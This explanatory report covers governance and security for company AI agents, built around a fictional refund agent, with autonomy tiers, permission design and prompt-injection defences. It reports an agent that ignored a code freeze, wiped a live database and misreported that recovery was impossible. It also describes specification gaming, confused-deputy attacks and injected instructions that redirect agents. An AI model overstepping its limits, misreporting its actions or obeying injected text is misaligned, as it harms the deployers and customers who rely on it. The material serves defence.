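# Building trustworthy AI agents in companies: why it is hard, and what it means for assurance

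## What a company's AI agent is and who is responsible for its parts

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. At first companies mostly used these models as chatbots, which answer a question and stop. An agent can also change a customer record, send an email or pay out money, and companies now use agents in customer service, finance, software development and IT operations. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of how these systems fail, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) explain that a person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but the same error can lead an agent with access to a financial account to take an action that is hard to reverse. Their working definition of an agentic system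 also specifies that humans check on it far less often than it acts.

### One refund request, step by step

In this fictional example, an online retailer's agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders and pays refunds. The retailer receives 20,000 refund requests a month. Of these, 16,000 are for £50 or less and average £25. Another 3,600 are for between £50 and £500, and 400 are for more than £500. One customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a £32 refund.

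The agent's software first assembles the context, a text containing the retailer's standing instructions (who qualifies for a refund, when to involve staff), a description of each tool the agent may call, and the customer's email. The model reads the context and responds with a request to call a tool, here the order lookup, with the order number filled in. The model has no direct connection to the order database, so the surrounding software runs the lookup and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the whole context again.

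The order includes two kettles at £32 each, delivered four days ago. The model could now refund one kettle, write back to ask whether both broke, or pass the case to a member of staff. Suppose it requests a £32 refund. The software sends the request to the payment system and adds the confirmation to the context. The model then writes a short reply to the customer and stops.

Agents in general run on some version of this loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an explainer from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an expense claim. The agent transcribes, sorts and submits the receipts, and the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap amount, so it asks the employee whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. That step was not in its original plan.

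An agent's model reads text and chooses what to do next. A tool is a software function the agent can call, such as a database query, a payment or an email. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools and runs its actions. Memory is whatever the harness stores and later gives back to the model, which retains nothing itself between calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides memory into the text the model can take in at once, a scratchpad for the current task, and a long-term store such as a database. In the retailer's case, the long-term store might hold a note that this customer has already reported two cracked kettles this year.

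The term "harness" has no settled definition. Anthropic's explainer uses it for the model's instructions and guardrails (checks that can block or escalate an action). A week earlier, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) had also included the loop, the tools and the handling of context. The wider meaning is more useful to a company because it covers all the software that someone can change without changing the model.

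*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of agents that write software, reports that harness code changes much faster than developers retrain models. One update can alter which tools the agent has, what the model can read or when the loop ends. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reviews evidence that differences in the harness change what a fixed model can do. Both papers concern coding agents, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to coding, so a retailer that has kept the same model all year may still have a different agent than it started with.

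### Why nobody can list the steps in advance

Ordinary refund software follows rules that a programmer wrote before release. For example, it might pay a refund if the parcel arrived within the last 30 days and the amount is £50 or less, and otherwise put the request in a queue for staff. Anyone who can read the code can work out when the software will pay. But such software struggles with an email saying that one kettle is cracked and the other is probably fine but makes a noise. Companies use agents to handle emails like this.

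A company that uses an agent gives up control over how the agent reaches its goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the people who use the agent, from "solution autonomy", which the agent receives. The retailer sets the goal of settling refund requests fairly, and the agent chooses the steps and revises them as it gets new information. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of steps. An agent with four tools and ten steps could call those tools in 4<sup>10</sup> different sequences, or about a million. Each call could also contain different amounts, order numbers and wording, so nobody can list all the possibilities before release.

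Large conventional programs also have more paths than anyone could list, but a written rule governs every branch, so an engineer can reason about the rule without tracing each path. In the agent, no line of code determines whether it refunds one kettle or asks about both.

An agent that completes a task correctly once may not do so the next time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that agents may chain tools together in "unanticipated sequences". It also warns that prompts that look identical can lead to different actions, because the model's behaviour is partly random and its context and surroundings vary. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent that reads customer records and moves money is close to the limit of that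 advice, even at £25 a refund.

The retailer can, however, list the agent's tools and their permissions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes this distinction between an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely the agent decides among them, and companies can grade it in tiers. If none of the agent's tools can access customers' bank details, the agent cannot change them, whatever sequence of steps it chooses.

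Most agents in business combine fixed rules with some autonomy, according to IMDA. In the refund case, the model might work out from the email what the customer wants, while ordinary code checks the delivery date and the amount. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends checking that a task really needs an agent, since otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice", meaning ordinary rule-following software.

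Some companies divide work among several agents, an arrangement called a multi-agent system. The agents may work in sequence, under a supervising agent, or side by side, handing tasks to one another. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, uses three agents, working mainly in sequence, to draft sections of internal reports. Dividing the work can improve safety because each agent can have fewer tools and narrower permissions, but it also creates failures that no single agent would produce. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent does its job properly, but the customer is promised a refund and then refused it. Testing the two agents separately would not reveal this conflict. Researchers are still studying how far multi-agent risks differ in kind from those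 of a single agent.

### Who can see and change what

Few retailers would build all of this themselves. A model developer trains the model. A platform vendor sells the software on which agents run, and other firms supply individual tools. An integrator, often a consultancy, builds or configures the agent for its client. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and answers for its use. Users are the employees or customers who deal with it. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and a company that builds its own agent is both integrator and deployer. For the refund agent, the division would typically look like this:

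| Party | In the refund example | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | The model's test results and known weaknesses, but little of how the retailer uses it | The model, and how long each version stays available |
| Platform vendor | The company whose software runs the agent | The harness and its technical records | The harness, including built-in guardrails |
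| Tool provider | The payment company | Calls to its own tool | How the tool works and how it describes itself to the model |
| Integrator | The consultancy that set up the agent | The configuration, and the retailer's systems during the project | Instructions, tool connections and limits |
| Deployer | The retailer | Its customers, policies and losses, plus whatever records its suppliers provide | The task, the permissions, the staff checks, and whether the agent runs at all |
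| User | The customer with the cracked kettle | The agent's replies | The wording of the request |

Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has complete information. They give three reasons why the company using an agent may never learn of a risk. A supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may have created the risk without noticing. Or the risk may come from the combination of parts and appear only once the agent is in use.

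The last of these is the most awkward, because asking suppliers better questions will not reveal it. Suppose the payment company's tool returns the word "pending" for a refund that has been sent but has not yet cleared. The model treats this as a failed payment and sends the refund again. The payment tool works as its maker intended, and the model developer has never seen it. The fault lies in the connection between the model and the tool, and the retailer discovers it when both refunds appear on its bank statement.

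The EU's AI Act covers part of this chain, with separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act expects companies further down the chain to manage risks using what those above them disclose. Yet model providers cannot fully foresee risks that arise only with a particular set of tools in a particular setting. Companies that make tools for agents are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so it leaves their part mainly to contracts. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, in fields such as education and the administration of justice, so they probably don't cover an agent that issues refunds for kettles. Legislators have postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

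(The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who reads further. In the AI Act, as here, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Reed and colleagues call that organisation the "user" and reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model.)

Sources differ on who should answer for a wrong refund. IMDA holds the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for what it does, however many suppliers are involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a scheme in which a register would record who holds each layer of a system, and whoever controls the layer that failed would be liable. Naming the deployer as owner would not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. Reed and colleagues take a position between these two. The company using the agent would keep the main responsibility, but regulators would also look at what each supplier contributed, knew and could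 have prevented. Microsoft helped to fund their research, though a large cloud supplier has little to gain from that conclusion.

The layered scheme is fairer in principle, but it works less well for failures like the double refund, which don't belong to any single layer. For now, a retailer would be wise to assume that the customer, the bank and the regulator will all come to it first. It needs enough information and control to answer them, which depends partly on what its vendors are willing to disclose.

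### Confidence in a deployment, for a stated use

A company's agent is trustworthy when people have justified confidence in the whole deployment for a stated use. A deployment is one agent as installed: the model version, the harness, the tools and credentials, the data it can reach, and the person or team that owns it. Anthropic warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. As a model developer, Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue from a legal perspective that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions.

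They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its own offices in 2025. The first attempt lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into steep discounts. A second version, with newer models and better oversight tools, did much better there. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its record in Anthropic's offices did not predict how it would perform at the newspaper. This was a single trial, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used, so it doesn't show how often agents fail today.

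The stated use matters just as much, because the retailer might gather enough evidence to trust its agent with refunds up to £50 and still have no good reason to trust it with larger ones. Good results on thousands of £25 refunds are weak evidence about a £900 claim, which is worth a fraudster's time and costs 36 times as much to get wrong. The 4,000 larger requests are a fifth of the total, but they come to at least £380,000 a month, since 3,600 are for more than £50 and 400 for more than £500. The 16,000 small requests come to £400,000.

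Four kinds of work help a company reach such a judgement, and practitioners often confuse them. Advice is a recommendation about what the company should do. An evaluation is a structured test of how an agent behaves on chosen tasks. An audit is a check of a deployment and its records against stated criteria, such as a policy, a contract or a standard. Assurance, which comes in several types, means gathering evidence about a system and reporting a conclusion that others can rely on.

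A consultant who suggests a £50 limit to the retailer is giving advice. A tester who runs 500 old customer emails through the agent and counts the wrong payments is doing an evaluation. Someone who checks whether last quarter's refunds stayed within the limit is doing an audit. An independent assessor provides assurance by examining the evidence and signing a conclusion that the retailer's insurer can use to decide whether it can depend on the limit.

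## Deciding what the agent may do and enforcing the limits

A £50 limit on refunds takes for granted that an agent should be paying refunds at all. The six cyber security agencies behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) and its partners released on 1 May 2026, start a step earlier. They want a company to work out what could go wrong before it adopts an agent, and they sort the risks into five categories:

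- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way a company assembles the agent, for example with a third-party component that has too many rights.
- Behaviour risks cover an agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, and one that an attacker manipulates.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one fault can spread.
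- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which step or component caused an outcome.

A company can deal with much of the first two before the agent starts work, because they depend on what the company connects the agent to and lets it do.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, for repetitive work, to consider "a full spectrum of solutions", which includes cutting back or dropping processes of little value. Ordinary rule-following software belongs on that spectrum, though they don't name it, and OpenAI recommends it directly. The retailer could use a web form that asks for the order number and a photograph, which would let conventional code settle many of the claims. If a large share of the claims concern cracked kettles, better packaging might remove more risk than any control on the agent.

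Some companies make this decision with a fixed set of questions. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes the set used at Bradesco, a Brazilian bank. For each proposed use, staff answer whether it touches personal data, whether it works live or on batches of stored cases, and whether a person has to stay involved. The combination of answers determines the risk level and the controls. The refund agent handles personal data and works live, so its risk level would presumably be near the highest.

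Taken literally, the agencies' advice would rule out much of what banks already do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. At DBS, a Singaporean bank, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. At BNY, an American bank, 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform. Each week Stripe, a payments company, accepts more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review. These figures come from the companies or their suppliers. They show how much firms use agents but not how often the agents go wrong.

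DBS's agents fail half of the agencies' test because a corporate borrower's accounts are sensitive. They roughly pass the other half because they only write drafts, which a banker can still correct. At Stripe, the code matters a great deal, but a person likewise decides whether to accept it. Both firms let agents work with sensitive material but keep their actions easy to undo. This seems a reasonable departure from the agencies' advice, though a draft can still mislead its reader and data can still leak.

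The agencies evidently expect departures from their main advice too, since they also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which a company following that advice would rarely need. The advice works better as a default that a company needs a good reason to depart from. The refund agent departs from it on both counts, so the retailer has to keep each action small and limit the total loss.

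### The four parts of an operating boundary

Hsu and colleagues, whose lead author is a former acting head of the main US regulator of national banks, propose a standard way to write such limits down. They call the result an operating boundary. It states how autonomously the agent acts, where it works, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and which controls surround it. In their notation, the scope of a deployment is

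S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O the operating domain, A⁺ the permitted actions, A⁻ the prohibited ones and C the controls. The idea comes partly from automated driving, where the safe level of automation depends on the conditions in which the car is driving. A company can claim that its agent is reliable only inside all of these limits, and the claim lapses once the agent crosses any of them.

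There are five autonomy tiers. Each depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it can't continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to, since a person is already doing the work | Summarises a claim for an employee, who decides and pays |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The same person | Drafts one reply, which the employee edits and sends |
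| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person who approves | Looks up the order, prepares the refund and waits |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | A person, once the agent asks | Pays ordinary refunds and passes doubtful ones to staff |
| T4 | Works within its limits with no approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside them | The system itself, which moves into a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards | Pays refunds overnight with nobody on duty, and leaves a request unpaid if anything fails |

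If nobody has specified the limits or the fallback, the deployment has no tier and counts as "unprofiled". The company should then specify what is missing or formally accept the deployment as a high risk.

The tier describes how an agent operates in practice, even if its settings differ. Hsu and colleagues would class an agent set up for T2 as T3 if its approvers click "yes" to everything. They also point out that a higher tier isn't always more dangerous. A T4 agent that stops safely by itself may be less risky than a T3 agent that depends on a distracted employee.

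The operating domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The refund agent's domain might be refunds for household goods that customers in the UK bought from the retailer's own website. The agent should also recognise when a case is outside its domain. If the owner of the cracked kettle writes that it scalded a child, the agent should stop and hand the case to a person, even though the refund is still £32.

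Actions fall into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading, analysing and drafting come first, followed later by contacting a customer, then moving money, and finally changing access rights and creating further agents. Considering actions alone, Hsu and colleagues therefore rate an agent that reads files with full autonomy as less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. But the classes ignore amounts. A refund moves money and is irreversible whether it is for £5 or £5,000, so any limit on its size has to be set in the controls.

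The boundary lists both permitted and prohibited actions. In a worked example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes. It may not accept its own changes, release them, alter access controls or read secrets such as passwords. The list of prohibited actions is useful to testers because it gives them specific things to try.

Hsu and colleagues catalogue 55 controls, from the model's tendency to flag irreversible steps to hard spending limits in the tools. Their scheme is still a working draft, and they don't yet know whether different reviewers would put the same agent in the same tier. A company doesn't need to wait for the answer, because it will need to write down these four things even if the labels change.

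### What a vague goal leaves open

When a goal leaves something out, an agent can do what the goal literally asks but defeat its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent whose task is to maximise the time a system stays running. Security updates often require a restart, which reduces running time, so the agent might switch the updates off and leave the system without their protection.

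This can happen without any ill will on the agent's part. Whoever wrote the goal wanted the system to be both available and secure, but mentioned only availability because the need for security seemed obvious. "Settle refund requests quickly" has the same flaw, because the fastest way to settle a request is to pay it without checking whether it is valid. An employee would probably fill such gaps with common sense, and a model often will too, but the company can't predict which ones the model will fill badly.

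More careful wording helps. The agencies recommend specific objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules, and the retailer could tell its agent to settle requests "according to the policy, without paying claims that the order record contradicts". But nobody can list every bad shortcut. In the uptime example, it is more dependable to make the agent unable to change the update settings, so that even a badly written goal can't lead to that particular bad outcome.

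### Turning the boundary into permissions

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The rule is much older than AI agents, but agents make it harder to follow because a company that doesn't know which steps an agent will take is tempted to allow all of them.

The agent needs its own identity. If it borrows an employee's login, it can do everything that employee can do, and the records will show its actions under the employee's name. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, which the company regularly compares with the agents actually running. Any agent missing from the register gets no access. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, also warns against treating a user's access and an agent's as interchangeable. A manager may be entitled to see every customer's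 history, but an agent answering one customer's email for that manager needs only that customer's history.

Credentials, the keys or tokens an agent uses to prove its identity, should expire quickly, because a thief can use a permanent key until someone notices the theft. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete and, for high-impact actions, credentials that the system issues only when they are needed.

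Systems should also check permission at every call. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts, and the system checks its permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the company had added without much review. The agent keeps relying on the old "allow" decisions, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request again would have given the system a chance to refuse.

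Hsu and colleagues list payment caps by value (the size of each payment), volume (the number of payments) and velocity (how fast they go out). A company needs more than one of these, because a cap of £50 per payment does not stop ten payments of £48 on the same £480 order.

Test and live systems need separate credentials, so that an agent testing a change on copied data cannot access the real data. Agents that can create other agents also need limits. The agencies would bar an agent from changing its own privileges. They would also bar it from delegating work without approval, unless the grant expires and is recorded. Splitting an action among several agents can also hide it. One agent may retrieve the bank details, another prepare the payment and a third submit it, so that the group can move money although no member could do so alone. The company therefore has to set limits for the group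 as well as for each agent.

This is manageable for one refund agent, but harder for a bank where 20,000 employees are building agents. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the shared platform should set an upper limit on what any agent built on it can do, with dangerous actions "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in that limit affects every agent at once.

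### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the problem with a fictional procurement agent.

The company wants its procurement agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers without delays, so it grants the agent broad access to the finance systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when the agent goes live. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop checking it. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The tool can't approve payments, but it can send requests to an agent that can. The attacker words these requests carefully to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alarm, and in the records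 it looks like a trusted agent's routine activity.

The attacker did not need to break into the finance system, because every payment came from an identity with permission to make payments. A system that checks only whether the agent may approve payments will let such payments through, even when the check works correctly. The system also needs to check on whose behalf the agent is acting and whether that person or tool could have requested the payment directly.

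In the retailer's case, the customer with the cracked kettle has some claim on one order but none on other customers' orders, so the software should attach that customer's identity to the case and allow refunds only on their orders and only to the original payment card. If the email contains a hidden instruction to refund a different account (an attack known as prompt injection), the agent may well follow it, but the payment will fail. This check stops the customer from reaching other people's money, but it can't verify that the kettle is cracked.

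Least privilege also limits what an attacker can gain from a confused deputy. If the procurement agent had only been able to prepare payments, the same requests would have produced suspicious drafts for someone in finance to read.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

An agent can break a limit that exists only in its instructions, as one did in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and hosting software. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent, in capital letters, to do nothing further without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

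The freeze was text in the agent's context. It made some actions less likely, but the database checks credentials, and the agent's credentials still allowed deletion. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of the cause because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true. The permission to delete the database is easier to examine, and removing it would have prevented the deletion whatever the cause.

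Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced two limits that would be enforced outside the model. The company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and it would add a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them.

This was one case, and models have improved since. A current model may be much less likely to ignore a freeze, but an instruction still can't make the action impossible. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reached the same view from interviews with 154 executives, in a report that Markovic summarises. It advises companies to set security limits outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". AWS sells the infrastructure for such limits, but the six agencies, which have nothing to sell, recommend the same approach.

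### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In a much larger case, in October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The theft involved the company's own AI tool, although less is known about the tool than the headlines suggest. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the sequence of events from the company's incident report.

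In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a fake company, this engineer downloaded a coding test that infected the computer with malware. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises wallet transactions. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, before moving on to bitcoin and others.

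The AI tool therefore helped the attackers reach two more engineers, which was one step in a five-month operation. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says that the other steps were classic ones, including an overly broad deployment permission, and that "None of it required a model". According to Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), Binance's report is preliminary and does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

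Binance's management has since cautiously linked the theft to permissions. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that co-chief executive Yi He said on 28 November that the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. Binance will now limit employees to the information their jobs require, and has invited three outside security companies to audit it. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), also attributes to Yi He the view that overly broad access for internal AI tools may have contributed to the theft, but adds that investigators have not established the final technical cause.

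These accounts don't establish whether the tool was an agent, what it could reach or how the attackers used it. If it had wider access than the engineer whose computer they controlled, it was a confused deputy. If it had only the engineer's access, it saved the attackers time but gave them no new access. Yi He's remarks are more consistent with the tool having wider access, but they don't prove it.

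Short-lived credentials would have been of limited use if the attackers still controlled the developers' machines and could obtain new ones. A cap on how much the authorising service releases in a few minutes would have helped more, because it limits the loss regardless of who makes the request or whether an AI tool is involved.

### Three bands of refund

The retailer can now write its own boundary. It groups refunds into bands by item price and treats each band as a separate deployment with its own credentials, because Hsu and colleagues' scheme applies each tier to a whole deployment.

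| Price of item | Requests a month | Tier | What the agent may do | What the payment software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 or less | 16,000 | T3 | Pay the refund, or pass the case to staff | At most £50 per payment, one refund per item, original card only, and a daily total |
| Over £50, up to £500 | 3,600 | T2 | Prepare the refund | No payment until an employee approves it with their own login |
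| Over £500 | 400 | T0 | Read the order and summarise the claim | No refund request from the agent accepted |

In the middle band, the agent must not hold the credential that approves payments. Sure describes a similar arrangement in which a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but can't send the payment instruction until it has the required approval.

The retailer's payment company may not offer controls this fine. If it only lets the retailer switch refunds on or off, the retailer needs a small program of its own between the agent and the payment company. That program keeps the payment key hidden from the agent, checks each request against the table and forwards only those that pass. It is ordinary code, so an engineer can read it and test every rule.

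The daily cap limits the loss from faults that repeat. Small refunds average about 533 a day, or £13,300, so the retailer might set the cap at £20,000. If someone discovers a wording that makes the agent pay every claim, the retailer can lose at most £20,000 overnight, however many emails arrive. But the cap can also block honest claims on a busy day. If 1,200 honest customers ask for £25 each just after Christmas, the agent reaches the cap after 800 refunds, and the other 400 customers have to wait for staff to raise it.

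The limits make the agent less useful mostly in the two higher bands. These bands contain one request in five and close to half the money or more, and each request still needs a person. Suppose an employee costs £20 an hour and takes three minutes to check a prepared refund. Each check then costs £1, so checking the middle band takes 180 hours and costs £3,600 a month. Checking the small refunds too would take another 800 hours and cost another £16,000 a month.

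The £1 cost of a check also gives a rough way to choose the threshold. If reviewers caught every wrong payment, checking £25 refunds would save money only if more than one in 25 were wrong. For £300 refunds, the figure is one in 300. An agent that wrongly pays one claim in a hundred should therefore work alone on the small refunds and under supervision on the larger ones. In practice reviewers miss some errors, which makes each check worth less. The retailer also doesn't know the agent's error rate yet, so it would be sensible to require approval for every refund at first and relax the rule later. AWS recommends the same gradual approach, which it compares to a new employee's probation.

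Limits can also do more harm than good if they are slow to change. Some of the companies that AWS interviewed still apply reviews designed for six-month IT projects to work that takes days, and according to Markovic, some of their teams have stopped asking for permission. Such a team may run an agent under an employee's login, with no cap. Similar pressure to move quickly probably led to Binance's looser permissions. The retailer should be able to raise a cap or add a tool within a day or two, with a named person responsible for the decision.

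Even well-enforced limits leave room for bad judgement. Suppose the band depended on the refund the agent proposes, not the price of the item, and a customer asked for £60 back on a broken toaster. An agent told to settle cases promptly could offer £50 at once to avoid the wait for approval. It would break no rule, and the customer would be £10 short. Using the item's price prevents this, but then a customer who would accept £10 off a scratched £60 toaster has to wait for an employee to approve it.

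## Guarding against hostile instructions and wrong actions

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the text it reads still influences what it does within those limits. Suppose the owner of the cracked kettle emails to ask for £32 for one kettle, and pastes in an old reply from the retailer's staff about a different order that includes the sentence "Please refund both items in full." The customer means no harm, but the model receives the retailer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the email as one stream of text, so it may take the pasted sentence as an instruction from staff and refund both kettles.

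Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads a text and follows part of it as if it were an instruction from its owner. Here it happens by accident, but an attacker can also plant such a sentence. Syed and colleagues trace the problem to a basic weakness in current models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. The harness can mark where the email begins and ends, and developers can train models to give less weight to text inside the marks. Microsoft uses a version of this technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It helps, but training makes the model likely, not certain, to give the marked text less weight. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language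 model has no separate input for commands.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that this type of attack, called prompt injection, may never be fully solved. Companies therefore add guardrails that check what the model reads, does and sends out.

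### Filtering the email before the agent reads it

An input filter checks each email before it reaches the agent's model. Many filters are models trained on examples of attacks, so they can catch wordings that nobody has listed. A fixed list of banned phrases costs less to run and always gives the same answer, but it misses paraphrases and goes out of date. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that trained filters make attacks harder, because the attacker has to get past the filter as well as manipulate the agent. It adds that these filters can't guarantee to stop every attack.

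Training agents on more injection attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

False alarms are the larger problem for a company whose customers are nearly all honest. Suppose 20 of the retailer's 20,000 monthly emails are hostile, and it buys a filter that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest emails. The filter catches 19 attacks and misses one, but it also flags about 400 honest emails, so only about one alarm in 22 is real.

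Catching every hostile email would hardly change this, because it would add only one real alarm to the same 400 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more. The filter would then flag about 20 honest emails, and nearly half of its alarms would be real, although a filter that flags fewer emails usually misses more hostile ones.

If the retailer blocks every flagged email, it turns away 400 honest customers a month, quite possibly including the one who pasted in the old reply. If employees read the flagged emails instead, at the earlier rate of £1 and three minutes each, checking all 419 costs £419 and takes 21 hours. The filter saves at most £950, assuming each of the 19 attacks would have won a £50 refund. If the model would have ignored 99 out of 100 attacks anyway, the saving drops to about £10.

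For small refunds, then, a filter with human review may cost more than it saves. It could be worth the cost for an agent that can email out the customer database, because one missed attack could cost far more than £50. The retailer could also handle alarms more cheaply by sending flagged customers to a web form, which takes them a few minutes and requires no staff time. The filter adds some delay to every message, which customers won't notice over email but might in a live chat.

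### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

A filter tries to recognise bad text. A separation design assumes that some will get through and restricts what it can affect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns for achieving this:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the company gives up |
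|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Lead to the wrong choice from the list | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email | Changing course in response to what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that don't divide up this way |
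| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt what the reading model returns | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | Change the content that the program handles | Tasks that a program can't set out in advance |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself | Replies that depend on the original wording |

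The refund agent could use a simple version of the dual model. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with the order number, the item and a reason from a fixed list: broken, late, wrong item or other. Ordinary code then checks the order and decides whether to pay. The pasted sentence might still lead the model to enter two kettles instead of one, but nothing in an email can make the code skip the order check or open another customer's record.

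Limiting the agent to listed reasons removes some of the flexibility that made it attractive. A customer's complaint that their second kettle "makes a noise" fits none of those reasons, so the case goes to staff. If that happened with a tenth of the 16,000 small requests, employees would have 1,600 more cases to check each month, at a cost of £1,600.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends the dual model to tasks that vary between requests. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to send the courier the delivery record for the broken kettle. A planning model reads only this request and writes a short program that finds the courier's latest email, extracts the reply address and emails the record to that address. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the courier's email and returns the address. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

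Hidden text in the courier's email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. But the text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter checks the labels before each tool call. If the address came from an outside email and the record contains a customer's home address, the company's policy can stop the message.

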